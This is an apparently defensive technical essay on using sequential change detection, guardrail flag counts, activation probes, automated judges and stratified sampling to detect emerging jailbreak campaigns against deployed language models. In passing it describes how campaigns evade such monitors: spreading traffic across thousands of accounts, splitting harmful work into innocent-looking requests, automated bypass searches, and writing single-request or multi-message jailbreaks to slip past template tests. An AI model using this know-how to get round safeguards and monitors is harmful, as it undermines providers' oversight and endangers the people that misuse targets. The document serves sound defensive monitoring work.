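# Sequential detection of emerging jailbreak campaigns in deployed language model traffic

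## What a jailbreak campaign is and how a sequential monitor would catch it

Sequential change detection is a branch of statistics for data that arrive one observation at a time. It studies how quickly an observer can detect a change in the process behind the data while limiting false alarms. *Quickest Change Detection* (2012) traces the earliest results to Shewhart and Page, who worked on quality control. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) lists many later uses, including power networks, internet traffic and epidemics.

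Large language model providers face the same kind of problem. A few of the many conversations they serve are attempts to get help that the model should refuse. Providers want to know within hours or days when such attempts become more common or start to succeed.

A jailbreak is a prompt, or a series of prompts, that gets a model to give help its safeguards should refuse. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, a February 2026 post by the UK's AI Security Institute, describes "specially written prompts designed to evade these safeguards". *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) splits a jailbreak into an exploit, the wording that gets past the model's safeguards, and a payload, the harmful request. Some exploits work with almost any payload. People can copy and share those, so one discovery can lead to thousands of attempts.

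A guardrail is a classifier or rule that screens prompts or answers and can block them or flag them as suspicious. The flag rate is the share of conversations that get flagged. Some flagged conversations are harmless, and some jailbreaks pass without a flag. Guardrails also become less accurate over time. Piet and colleagues trained a detector on one month of data from early 2023 and didn't update it. Its miss rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over the next nine months. That rate of decay is out of date because both jailbreaks and detectors have changed, but the cause remains, since people keep inventing new exploits. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) conclude in *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* that operators should treat attacks as a normal operating condition and watch for them after deployment, in addition to using testing and guardrails. Their list of misuse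 signals includes repeated attempts to get past a refusal.

A campaign is a series of many related jailbreak attempts by one operator or by many users who share a method. The change point is the unknown time at which the distribution of the data changes. For a jailbreak monitor, this is usually when a campaign's traffic begins.

### A provider with 400 flags a day

Suppose a provider handles 800,000 conversations a day, a number invented for this example, and its guardrail flags 0.05% of them, a published rate from a guardrail in production. The guardrail would then flag 400 conversations a day.

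If flags arise independently and at a steady rate, the daily count follows a Poisson distribution, whose standard deviation is the square root of its mean. A mean of 400 gives a standard deviation of 20. With no campaign, the count would lie between 380 and 420 on about two days in three, and between 360 and 440 on about 19 days in 20. The standard deviation of real counts is larger than 20, because use follows the working week and people often ask related things at the same time. The campaign sizes below are also invented.

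### Three kinds of campaign

When someone posts a jailbreak online, a few people try it and then many do, so the daily number of flags rises gradually. The senders are unconnected, so a search for linked accounts would find nothing. Suppose the method adds two flags on the first day and two more each day than the day before. On day 20 it adds 40, bringing the expected total for that day to 440, a level that ordinary traffic exceeds about once every six weeks.

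There is little evidence on the real shape of such ramps. Piet and colleagues simulated daily use from archived votes on JailbreakChat, a website where people rated jailbreaks in 2023. In half of the draws, the chance of picking a jailbreak depended on its total votes, and in the other half on how fast those votes were rising. They also dropped each jailbreak's votes from before its peak voting day and treated that day as its first appearance. Their data therefore show one jailbreak displacing another over months but omit the early days of a spread, which matter most for monitoring.

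One operator working through many accounts produces a step in the flag count, which rises when the operation starts and stays at the higher level until it ends. The increase can be very small in any one account. For example, 20 extra flags a day spread across 1,000 accounts is one flag per account every 50 days.

The best public figures on such operations come from distillation campaigns, which train one model on another's answers. The operators wanted to copy Claude, Anthropic's model, and had little interest in harmful answers, so the figures help show how operators spread traffic but are of little use for estimating how often it would be flagged. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes a reseller network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the campaign's prompts with unrelated customers' requests. A later report, Anthropic's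 *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), describes a campaign that peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or roughly 850 per account. After Anthropic banned one pool of accounts, the operator quickly moved the traffic to a second pool. The campaign's traffic ends in the banned accounts, but a total for the whole service would dip and then recover.

Attackers have spread harmful work in the same way. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) describes a hacking operation against thirty victims in which the attackers split the work into small, innocent-looking requests. Anthropic recognised the operation only by combining evidence from separate sessions. Requests like these may draw no flags at all, in which case a monitor would need to track something other than the number of flags.

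An automated search for a bypass produces a large burst of flags, then none. Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues (2026) report in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* that one such search needed hundreds of thousands of queries, and they think that monitoring whole batches of traffic may be able to detect it. Even if the guardrail flagged only one query in a hundred, 500,000 queries would add 5,000 flags, more than the provider in the example normally gets in twelve days. If those flags came within a day or two, almost any monitoring rule would detect the increase.

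Once a search finds a bypass, requests that use it pass the guardrail, and the flag count falls back to normal while someone exploits it. The burst of flags during the search may therefore be the only warning in the flag data. Anthropic saw the same sequence in a distillation case, where a lab sent a trial run of over 12,000 requests, most of which failed, and then built a larger campaign on the ones that had worked.

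### One prompt and a stream of prompts

A guardrail scores one prompt or conversation at a time. A stream is a series of counts or scores watched over time, such as the daily number of flags for one topic. Qian, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources*, point out that guardrails do not track whether the stream as a whole has moved away from known attack methods. AISI makes the same distinction between "single-interaction" defences and "batch-level" monitoring.

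The stream can hold information that no single prompt does, as the step of 20 extra flags shows. During the campaign the provider gets about 420 flagged conversations a day instead of the usual 400. A reviewer could read all 420 and find nothing odd, since each resembles the flagged conversations of any other day. The day's total is also inconclusive, because 420 is only one standard deviation above normal. Over 25 days, though, the surplus adds up to 500 flags, while the standard deviation of the total is 20 × √25 = 100, so the surplus is five standard deviations. The surplus grows in proportion to the number of days and the standard deviation only with the square root of that number, so even a small campaign eventually stands out if it lasts.

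This depends on a good baseline, the model of normal traffic against which the provider compares new counts. If the provider wrongly set its normal level at 380, it would find the same surplus of 500 flags in 25 days even without a campaign.

*The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) makes a more general version of the argument about time. If a campaign differs slightly but persistently from ordinary users, that difference determines how long a defender must watch to detect it. An operator can delay detection by imitating ordinary users more closely, but can avoid it entirely only if the campaign's traffic matches theirs exactly in every respect the provider measures.

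A monitor can pool evidence by adding up counts or by comparing content. Anthropic quotes a prompt that asks the model to act as an expert data analyst and says it "may seem benign on its own". But tens of thousands of variations on that prompt, sent from hundreds of coordinated accounts and all aimed at one narrow ability, suggest a campaign. Brown and colleagues built a monitor that groups similar conversations from different accounts and passes suspicious groups to a language model for review. In simulated traffic, it caught campaigns about 30% earlier than a monitor that scored each conversation alone, though the advantage shrank as the volume of harmless traffic grew.

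The gap was wider in Khilar's tests, where monitors that looked at one account at a time caught essentially none of the distillation campaigns planted in real chat logs, while a monitor of groups caught the plainer ones in 86% to 100% of test weeks. But the planted accounts made up at least 14% of all accounts in view. At shares of 2.5% or less, Khilar found no detector that both kept false alarms down and caught much. In the running example, the step of 20 flags comes from 1,000 accounts in a service with 800,000 conversations a day, so these results support the principle of pooling far better than any particular detection rate.

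Pooling also causes false alarms, because ordinary users' traffic can be correlated too. In Khilar's example, hundreds of students ask about the same problems before a homework deadline. A company's scripts can also send near-identical prompts from several accounts. Some real changes do not merit an alarm either. Qian and colleagues place a change point wherever an attacker switches methods, but their monitor is meant to react only if the new method has not appeared before. An alarm therefore shows that the data have probably changed, but someone still has to find out why.

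### Delay against false alarms

Detection delay is the time from the change point to the alarm. *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026) defines the average run length, or ARL, as the expected number of observations before an alarm in data without a change. The false-alarm rate is one divided by the ARL. A provider wants a short delay and a long ARL, but with any given rule, improving one worsens the other. *Quickest Change Detection* gives the extreme case of an alarm before the change point, which has no delay but is false.

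The simplest rule raises an alarm on any day when the count passes a fixed limit. If the daily counts are independent and Poisson, the provider with 400 flags a day could expect the following results, where delays count the first day of the campaign as day one.

| Alarm if flags exceed | Mean time to a false alarm | Mean delay, 20 extra flags a day | Mean delay, 40 extra flags a day |
|---|---|---|---|
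| 420 | 6.5 days | 2.1 days | 1.2 days |
| 440 | 44 days | 6.3 days | 2.1 days |
| 460 | about 650 days | 39 days | 6.1 days |

With the limit at 420, the provider detects the smaller campaign in about two days, but its staff also chase a false alarm nearly every week and may soon stop taking alarms seriously. Raising the limit to 460 spaces false alarms almost two years apart, but the smaller campaign then runs for more than five weeks before the monitor detects it. The higher limit delays detection of the larger campaign much less, so the delay a provider must accept for fewer false alarms depends on how small a campaign it hopes to catch.

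One weakness of this rule is that it ignores every earlier day. Five days in a row at 435 would not trip a limit of 440, although together they are strong evidence of a change. Rules such as CUSUM, which adds up evidence from one observation to the next, are better at detecting small, lasting shifts. Xie and colleagues illustrate this with simulated data whose mean rises at step 500 by a tenth of a standard deviation, too little to see on a plot. CUSUM raised the alarm 60 samples later. A lower threshold would have been faster, but it would also have produced a false alarm at step 112. The 60-sample delay comes from a single simulated run, so it is not an average.

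Making false alarms rarer therefore still delays detection with CUSUM, but by much less than with the fixed limit. When false alarms are rare, CUSUM's delay grows roughly with the logarithm of the ARL, so each tenfold increase in the time between false alarms adds about the same number of days. With the fixed limit, the table shows that a fifteenfold increase in ARL, from 44 to 650 days, makes the delay for the smaller campaign six times as long.

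Delay also depends on chance and on the statistic's value when the change occurs, so theorists report the average delay in a worst case. As *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* explains, Lorden's and Pollak's measures both assume the worst change point, but Lorden's also assumes the worst possible data before it, while Pollak's averages over that data. Lorden's measure is more pessimistic, but it may suit a provider whose opponents can choose when to attack.

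All these quantities are measured in observations, and the provider decides how much time each observation covers. Xie and colleagues note that a delay of 60 samples means two months with daily data and one second at 60 samples a second. If the provider in the example counted flags hourly, it would expect about 17 per count, with a standard deviation of about 4, and it could respond to a burst the same afternoon. But an ARL of 44 observations would then mean a false alarm every 44 hours, compared with every six weeks for daily counts.

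## Choosing what to count

Guardrail flags are the easiest signal to count, because the provider already records them and can total them within minutes. But their number depends on how well the guardrail works as well as how much misuse there is, and a successful jailbreak changes both.

### What the flag rate measures

Let π be the base rate, the share of conversations that are misuse. Let s be the guardrail's sensitivity, the share of misuse that it flags, and let a be its false positive rate, the share of all other conversations that it flags. The flag rate f is then

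f = πs + (1 − π)a

where πs is the contribution of real misuse and (1 − π)a is the contribution of false positives. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) uses the same formula for language models that grade other models' answers.

The 0.05% flag rate in the running example comes from *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which measured it on Anthropic's production traffic. Suppose that 8 of the provider's 800,000 daily conversations are misuse (the 8 is also invented) and that the guardrail flags 90% of them. That gives 7.2 true flags a day on average, so the other 392.8 of the 400 daily flags are false positives, and a is about 0.049%.

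Suppose people start sharing a jailbreak that the guardrail often misses. Misuse doubles to 16 conversations a day, while sensitivity halves to 0.45. The guardrail still produces 16 × 0.45 = 7.2 true flags a day, the same as before. False positives barely change, so the provider still gets 400 flags a day. No alarm rule applied to that total could detect the change, however long it ran. Yet the number of misuse conversations that pass without a flag has risen from 0.8 to 8.8 a day. There may be fewer actual bypasses, because the model itself refuses some of these requests.

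A drop in sensitivity would exactly cancel a rise in misuse only by coincidence, but it is likely to offset part of it, since people adopt a jailbreak because it works. If misuse tripled to 24 conversations a day while sensitivity halved, the provider would get only 3.6 more flags a day, and unflagged misuse would rise from 0.8 to 13.2 conversations a day.

The number of flags can also fall when the problem gets worse, as it does once an automated search has found a bypass. Under a rule that detects only rises, this fall would look like the end of the problem, so the monitor should detect falls too. Some falls will be caused by holidays, logging faults or a change to the guardrail's threshold, but the provider needs to know about most of those anyway.

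Even with constant sensitivity, the total number of flags is a poor measure of misuse this rare. Doubling misuse from 8 to 16 conversations a day would add 7.2 flags a day, while the daily count has a standard deviation of 20. The accumulated surplus would take 193 days to reach five standard deviations of the cumulative count. A 2% relative increase in the false positive rate would add slightly more flags than this doubling.

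One apparent way out is to solve the formula for the base rate, a method that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

π = (f − a) / (s − a)

This works only if the provider knows the current values of s and a. If the provider keeps using the old sensitivity of 0.9, the formula still gives 8 misuse conversations a day after the true number has reached 16. The estimate is also very noisy. A standard deviation of 20 flags becomes about 22 conversations, so a single day's estimate is 8 plus or minus 22. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) reports that the correction becomes unstable when s is close to a, as it would be for a jailbreak that the guardrail flags only slightly more often than harmless text.

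*Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a similar failure in production software agents that handle transactions. The automated judge caught only about a fifth of the known kinds of defect, and in one case reported no defects. The paper concludes that a near-zero rate from such a judge is "uninformative about true prevalence". A provider therefore needs a second measure of misuse, one whose sensitivity does not fall when the guardrail's does.

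### The candidate signals

The delays in this table are rough estimates, since they depend on how a provider stores and processes its logs.

| Signal | What it measures | When it arrives | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guardrail flags | Conversations that look suspicious to the guardrail | At once | Jailbreaks that get past the guardrail |
| Refusals | Requests that the model itself declines | With the answer | Jailbreaks that work |
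| Harmful answers, according to a second judge | Actual bypasses | Minutes to a day after the answer | Harm the judge does not recognise, and anything outside its sample |
| Near-copies of refused prompts | Repeated use of one method | Hours to days, once there are several copies | Thorough rewrites, and methods that never met a refusal |
| User reports | Harm that somebody noticed and reported | Days to weeks, if ever | Most jailbreaks, because the user wanted the answer |
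| Activation scores | Patterns inside the model that accompany misuse | While the model reads and writes | Methods unlike those in the training data |

Refusals have the same weakness as flags. The formula above applies to them if s is the share of misuse that the model refuses, and jailbreaks are designed to lower that share. Refusals are also hard to count. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) distinguishes explicit refusals from indirect ones, where the model seems to engage with a request but redirects it or leaves out what matters. A search for phrases such as "I cannot help" would miss the indirect kind. Each new version of the model is also likely to change the refusal rate.

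Near-copies are more useful, because a shared jailbreak keeps much of its wording when people insert different requests. Piet and colleagues relied on this when they merged two collections of jailbreaks, treating two prompts as the same jailbreak if their first 150 characters matched. An attacker could defeat this test by changing the opening line, so a provider would do better to compare the meaning of whole prompts. The most informative event is when the model answers a near-copy of a prompt it previously refused, since someone searching for a bypass may have just found one.

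User reports are a staple of content moderation, but they can be a poor measure of how common violations are. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest estimates the share of views that go to prohibited content. Across Pinterest's policies, that share correlates only weakly with confirmed user reports, partly because "some users do not report content they seek". The problem should be worse for a chatbot, because often only the person who wrote the jailbreak sees it. Reports from researchers or victims can still reveal a method that every automated signal missed, but there will be too few for a useful daily count.

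### Retraining the detector and re-testing the template

If a provider could keep its guardrail's sensitivity constant, flag counts would track misuse much better. Piet and colleagues tested whether regular retraining can keep it constant. Their JailbreaksOverTime dataset contains about 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts from late February to late December 2023.

About 3,000 of the jailbreaks simulate JailbreakChat traffic, drawn ten a day from 76 exploits. The draws were based on votes that the researchers took from 188 archived copies of the website, interpolating between the dates. The other 900 came from JailbreakHub, a collection of prompts from Reddit, Discord and two prompt-sharing sites. Its labels were too unreliable for training a detector, so the researchers relabelled the prompts, largely by hand, and kept only jailbreaks that would work with many different requests.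 Most of the exploits had no harmful request attached, so the researchers added one to each from other datasets.

The harmless prompts came from WildChat, a log of real chatbot conversations. To find jailbreaks hidden among them, the researchers ran every prompt through Mistral, a small open model, and read the 1,200 whose answers an automated moderation tool marked as toxic. They found 54 jailbreaks. Any jailbreak that failed on Mistral would have stayed in the harmless set. Jailbreaks make up a sixth of the finished dataset, compared with one conversation in 100,000 in the running example. The results therefore show how error rates change over time, but not how many flags a provider should expect.

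The detector was a small Llama model first trained on one month of human labels, and its miss rate climbed to 5.5% without updates. The researchers then tried weekly self-training. Each week, the current detector labeled that week's prompts, and the researchers added those labels to the training data and trained a replacement for the next week. With the false positive rate held at 0.1%, the fixed detector caught 95.8% of jailbreaks over the whole period and the self-trained one caught 99.7%. Retraining each week on human labels did no better than self-training.

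Self-training needs enough human labels at the start and frequent updates. With only one week of human labels, the self-trained detector could not reach a false positive rate of 0.1%. At 0.3%, it caught 97.3% of jailbreaks with weekly updates and 95.6% with monthly ones, compared with 95.5% for a detector without updates. Retraining the detector only on the half of the data it was least certain about also reduced its accuracy. Attackers could also poison a detector that learns from its own labels.

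The bigger limitation is that self-training works only while jailbreaks change slowly. Piet and colleagues tested it on two automated attacks that were absent from the dataset, GCG and AutoDAN, both of which add machine-generated text to a harmful request. Among the prompts that had produced harmful answers, the self-trained detector caught 14% of the GCG prompts and 10% of the AutoDAN ones. When a new kind of attack lowers sensitivity this much, the flag count stops tracking misuse. Retraining can also make the flag count jump on the day of an update, because each new detector has its own sensitivity and false positive rate. Running the old and new detectors on the same traffic for a while would show how much of a jump came from the update.

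For unfamiliar attacks, the researchers built a separate system called Active Monitoring, which tests what a prompt does to a model and ignores how it is worded. It works as follows:

1. A moderation tool checks the model's answer, and the process continues only if the answer looks harmful.
2. A language model separates the prompt into a reusable template and the harmful request inside it. In the researchers' tests, this succeeded 95% of the time.
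3. The system inserts ten other harmful requests into the template, each for a different type of harm, and sends the results to a model.
4. If the answers contain at least five different types of harm, the system classifies the template as a jailbreak.

Counting different harms rather than harmful answers avoids a common error. With some long prompts, the model repeats its original harmful answer instead of responding to the substituted request, which produces ten harmful answers of a single type.

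Active Monitoring caught 95.9% of the jailbreaks that had produced harmful answers and wrongly flagged 1% of harmless prompts. It caught 81.5% of all jailbreak attempts, because it does not flag those that fail. It was less accurate than the self-trained detector on the jailbreaks in the dataset, but it caught 79% of the successful GCG prompts and 51% of the successful AutoDAN ones. It also caught three quarters of the successful jailbreaks that the self-trained detector had missed. It tends to miss prompts written for a single harmful request, because they fail with any other request.

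The 1% false positive rate would be far too high for individual alarms. With 800,000 conversations a day, it would produce about 8,000 false positives, compared with 8 cases of misuse. The provider could instead group near-copies and test one prompt from each large group, which would also save computing time. Piet and colleagues suggest using the system to flag possible new threats for analysts. They ran their re-tests on Mistral, so a provider would need to repeat them on its own model to learn whether a template works there.

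All these error rates assume that attackers do not adapt to the detector. Apart from the GCG and AutoDAN tests, the study covers only handwritten, single-message jailbreaks that work with many requests. An attacker who knew how Active Monitoring worked could write jailbreaks that each work with only one request, or spread a jailbreak over several messages.

### Scores from inside the model

A language model's activations are the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. A probe is a small classifier that reads these activations and can give a score before the model has finished its answer. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes one example, the Iris Cyber Probe, which Reflection AI built for its Beam model.

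At every token, or word fragment, the probe reduces the activations from one layer of Beam to 64 numbers, uses them to update a running memory of the conversation, and produces a harm score between 0 and 1. It was trained on more than a million short passages from real use, outside vendors and automated attacks. A language model labelled each passage as harmful or harmless, so the probe can react to a harmful request and then return to a low score if Beam refuses. The probe has only about 350,000 parameters. Running the probe on its own GPU reduced Beam's throughput by 0.6% with 64 simultaneous users.

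The researchers set the alert threshold so that at most 5% of harmless sessions in a validation set would trigger an alert. At that setting, the probe caught 93.1% of harmful passages in new sessions, while Kimi K3, a large language model that read the same passages as text, caught 72.7%. With a limit of 1%, the probe caught 65.0% of harmful passages. At this stricter setting, it detected 92.1% of harmful sessions from the researchers' synthetic attacks but only 72.7% of those from deployment data, and the deployment figure is probably the better guide for a provider.

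The most relevant test for a monitor used recorded attacks that had already beaten Beam's other safeguards. An automated attacker had succeeded in 8.27% of its attempts. When the researchers replayed those successes, the probe flagged more than nine in ten of them, and the ones it missed made up 0.56% of all attempts. But the attacker had received no feedback from the probe, so it had no chance to adapt. For 16 of the 88 harmful behaviours in the test, the probe still missed at least one successful attack.

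The probe is also fast enough for any daily or hourly count. Its first alert came before the first harmful passage in 279 of 2,828 harmful test sessions, during it in 1,586 and after it in 795. It gave no alert in the other 168. A late alert is a problem for a provider that wants to block the answer, but it doesn't change that day's total.

False positives remain a difficulty. At the 1% setting, the probe flagged 0.09% of 3,217 harmless coding sessions from a separate collection, but 1.32% of the harmless deployment sessions in the main test. At those rates, the provider would get between about 700 and 10,600 false alerts a day. Because the scores contain more information than the alerts, the provider could also count conversations that score just below the threshold. A campaign might appear there if its operator had learned to avoid alerts but not to look entirely normal.

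The Iris probe covers only cyber misuse, under one fixed policy and on one model. A new model needs a new probe, which interrupts the series of scores. A probe's accuracy can also change when people use the service differently. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that existing probe designs performed poorly when conversations became much longer than those in training. The paper's new designs worked on long conversations, but broad reliability also required more varied training data.

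A probe can detect most jailbreaks on average and still miss nearly all of one kind. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested four detectors of this general type on twelve families of jailbreak, using four older open models. When they set thresholds to allow 5% false positives on curated prompts, one detector flagged between 12% and 27% of harmless prompts from real users. Setting the thresholds on real prompts fixed most of this but exposed large gaps in detection between families. On Llama-3, the same detector caught 74% of jailbreaks on average across the families, but only 0.2% of those in a family called SAA, which adds a chosen suffix to the request.

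Small adjustments to a detector can also produce changes that look like campaigns. On Llama-2, raising the false positive rate from 5.4% to 7.6% raised detection of SAA from 11% to 100%. On Llama-3, adding SAA-like examples to the detector's reference data raised detection of SAA from 0.2% to 100%, but lowered average detection of the other eleven families from 79% to 73%. After such an update, a provider would see flags rise for one kind of attack and fall for others, even if the attackers had changed nothing.

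Some tests on activations are not designed to measure harm. For instance, an alarm from Qian and colleagues' proposed monitor does not show whether a given prompt succeeded as a jailbreak.

### An independent count of bypasses

The most direct measure of bypass is the number of harmful answers in a sample of traffic that includes conversations the guardrail did not flag. Dobi and colleagues report that Pinterest has run a count of this kind daily for over a year. Its system draws a random sample of content, giving a higher chance of selection to items that many people saw and that safety models scored as risky. A language model then labels the sample against a written policy. The estimate weights each item in inverse proportion to its chance of selection, to correct for the uneven sampling. The safety models affect only which items are selected, not how they are labeled, so the estimate remains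 comparable when Pinterest changes its enforcement thresholds.

The provider in the example would need to sample unevenly. With 8 misuse conversations in 800,000, a plain random daily sample of 10,000 would include one about every ten days. But the guardrail's own score would be a poor basis for sampling, because the jailbreaks it misses would have the lowest chance of selection. The estimate would still be right on average, but it would jump whenever one of those rare conversations entered the sample and was weighted to represent thousands of others. Topic, similarity to refused prompts or a probe's score would be a better basis. Cunningham and colleagues found that a probe and a text classifier made more independent errors than two text classifiers did. However, their production guardrail already includes a probe, and in such a system the probe's score would not be independent of the guardrail's.

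Labelling errors matter even more than sampling. Dobi and colleagues calculate that if 0.1% of content breaks a rule and the judge wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, about half of the violations it reports are false. For the provider in the example, the same error rate in a plain sample of 10,000 would produce ten false reports a day and one real case every ten days. People would have to check every report, which is feasible at about ten a day. When an alert fires at Pinterest, the team labels the same items again and sends those with the most influence on the estimate to human experts before accepting the change as real.

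Jailbreaks also make answers harder to judge. *A Coin Flip for Safety* compared four automated judges with more than 6,000 human labels on answers that various attacks had produced. The judges' accuracy often fell to near chance, and many attacks looked more successful than they were. One reason attacks looked more successful is that trying thousands of variations gives a judge thousands of chances to wrongly call an answer harmful. An automated search for a bypass could therefore raise the count of harmful answers before it succeeds. The human labellers saw only answers that another judge had already called harmful, so the study provides little evidence about how many harmful answers judges miss.

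The meaning of "harmful" varies too. Tehabsim and colleagues checked 40 answers that a widely used judge had classified as harmful, and only 3 met a stricter test of whether somebody could act on them. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that judges often disagree about the same text, and that they are worse at assessing advice in regulated fields such as finance than at recognising violence. A constant bias matters less for a monitor than for a benchmark, because the monitor looks for changes. The provider should therefore keep the judge's model and instructions fixed for as long as possible, and re-label some old conversations when either has to change.

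With those precautions, even a mediocre judge can reveal a change that the flag count does not show. Suppose the provider runs a judge on every conversation, the judge finds half of all misuse regardless of the attackers' wording, and analysts remove its false reports. In the 30 days before the new jailbreak spreads, the judge finds 120 cases, of which the guardrail flagged 108. In the 30 days after, it finds 240, of which the guardrail again flagged 108. The number of cases found has doubled, and the flagged share, which directly estimates the guardrail's sensitivity, has fallen from 90% to 45%.

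This estimate fails if the judge and the guardrail miss the same conversations. Misuse could then double while the judge still found about 120 cases and the guardrail still appeared to flag 90% of them. The risk is greatest when both use the same underlying model, training data or part of the conversation. A judge that reads the finished answer and is built on a different model from the guardrail is less likely to miss the same conversations.

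## Base rates and the baseline

A guardrail that judges nearly every conversation correctly can still be wrong about most of the conversations it flags. Bayes' rule gives the precision, which is the share of flags that are real:

precision = πs / (πs + (1 − π)a)

As in the flag-rate formula, π is the base rate, s is the sensitivity and a is the false positive rate. The numerator is the misuse that the guardrail flags, and the denominator is everything it flags. When π is tiny, even a small a can make most flags false positives.

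People who estimate precision by intuition tend to ignore π, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) illustrates it with a 99% accurate medical test for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. A patient who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, because the healthy people who test positive far outnumber the sick.

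Axelsson then considers software that searches computer logs for break-ins. His imagined site produces a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each affecting ten records. If the software detects every intrusion and raises a false alarm on one in 100,000 harmless records, about 66% of its alarms are real. If it raises a false alarm on one in 1,000, only about 2% are real. Sensitivity matters much less. At the lower false alarm rate, cutting detection from 100% to 70% reduces the share of alarms that are real from 66% to 58%.

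In the running example, misuse makes up 8 of 800,000 conversations, or one in 100,000, which is half the rate of intrusions in Axelsson's example. With 90% sensitivity, about 7 of the 400 daily flags are real, a precision of 1.8%. Perfect sensitivity would raise precision only to 2.0%. For half of the flags to be real, false positives would have to fall from 393 a day to 7.

At such low precision, a reviewer at the provider would read about 55 flagged conversations for each real case. Axelsson found no experiments on how operators respond to false alarms in intrusion detection, but studies of power stations and factories suggest that most operators have stopped trusting a warning device by the time half its alarms are false.

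Low precision is less of a problem for monitoring the daily total than for reviewing flagged conversations. If the guardrail produced exactly 393 false positives every day, the provider could subtract them, but the number varies. If misuse tripled from 8 to 24 conversations a day, the guardrail would produce 14.4 more flags a day on average, or 0.7 of a standard deviation. The count would exceed 440 on about one day in ten, compared with one in 44 before, so no single day would reveal the change.

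A second check on the flagged conversations can make a rise in misuse much easier to detect. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which Claude gives a short safety assessment of each conversation after it responds. On Claude Fable 5, the method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier considered potentially harmful, with a false positive rate of 1%. It would produce 8,000 false flags a day if applied to all 800,000 conversations. If applied only to the 400 that the guardrail has already flagged, it would keep 5.6 real flags and 3.9 false ones, a precision of 59%. A tripling of misuse would then raise the number of flags from 9.5 to 20.8 a day, an increase of 3.6 standard deviations.

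That calculation is too favourable because it assumes the two checks make independent errors. The guardrail's false positives are harmless conversations that look like misuse, so a second check will probably flag more than 1% of them. If it flagged 10%, the tripling would amount to 1.7 standard deviations, still more than twice the figure for the unfiltered count. But the second check cannot recover misuse that the guardrail missed.

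### Auditing the rest of the traffic

Only about one unflagged conversation in a million is misuse, so ignoring any one of them is very safe, but the exceptions are hard to find. If reviewers read 5,000 random conversations a day, flagged or not, they would find one case of misuse about every 20 days. They would have a 22% chance of finding none in a month, and could then conclude, with 95% confidence, only that misuse was below 16 conversations a day.

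Stratified sampling makes better use of the same review effort. The provider divides the traffic into groups, or strata, reviews a larger share of the groups where misuse is more likely, and weights the results as Pinterest does.

The guardrail's own scores offer one way to form the strata. In the system that Cunningham and colleagues tested, a cheap probe reads everything and sends about 5.5% of traffic to a more expensive classifier, which helps make the final decision. At the provider, that would be 44,000 conversations a day. Suppose the guardrail misses 0.8 misuse conversations a day, of which 0.6 reach the second stage (an invented split). The provider could divide its 5,000 reviews like this:

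| Stratum | Conversations a day | Misuse a day | Reviewed a day | Cases found | Conversations each case represents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 400 | 7.2 | 400 | 7.2 a day | 1 |
| Reached the second stage, no flag | 43,600 | 0.6 | 3,600 | One every 20 days | 12 |
| Stopped at the first stage | 756,000 | 0.2 | 1,000 | One every 10 years | 756 |

The plain random sample would find a missed case only once every 200 days, so stratification finds them about ten times as fast. Stratification would also help with the new jailbreak described earlier, which raises missed misuse to 8.8 conversations a day. If three-quarters of those conversations reached the second stage, reviewers would find one every two days instead of one every 20. If none did, reviewers would find one about every 86 days. The provider should therefore average the lowest stratum over months and choose some of its sample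 using signals other than the guardrail's score.

Dobi and colleagues report that sampling by risk score made violations 6 to 11 times as common in Pinterest's samples. In a simulation, they found that making the chance of selection proportional to the score narrowed the confidence interval by about 46%. Making it proportional to the fourth power of the score produced an interval 2.9 times as wide as the proportional rule did, because a few items with very large weights dominated the estimate.

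### Correcting for the judge's errors

Reading 5,000 conversations at two minutes each would take 167 hours. A language model would have to judge most of them, and its errors would bias the result. The Rogan–Gladen formula, (f − a) / (s − a), can correct for this bias if f, s and a now describe the model. The provider can estimate s and a from a calibration set, a sample of conversations that people have labelled.

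The correction is too noisy to use on the guardrail's total, because a 2% error in the false positive rate looks like a doubling of misuse. People would have to label about 20 million harmless conversations to measure that rate even to within 1%.

The correction is much more practical among flagged conversations, because misuse makes up 1.8% of them instead of 0.001%. Suppose a judge reads a day's 400 flagged conversations and marks 90% of the misuse and 5% of the rest. It marks about 26 conversations, or 6.53%. The corrected share is (0.0653 − 0.05) / (0.9 − 0.05) = 0.018, which recovers the true count of 7.2. If people first label 25 days of flagged conversations, they will have about 9,800 harmless examples, enough to reduce the error from estimating the judge's false positive rate to about one conversation a day. The daily estimate would still vary by about 6 conversations in either direction,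 so the provider would need to average it over several weeks.

*Counting the Uncounted* (Rafe and Das, 2026) used a similar design to count crashes involving a pregnant person in 5,018,079 Texas police reports. A text-pattern search selected 6,840 reports, and a classifier confirmed 5,333 of them. The classifier also processed a random sample of 499,306 of the remaining reports to estimate how many cases the search had missed. After human checks and a Rogan–Gladen correction, the estimate was 5,467 crashes, with a 95% interval of 5,306 to 5,577.

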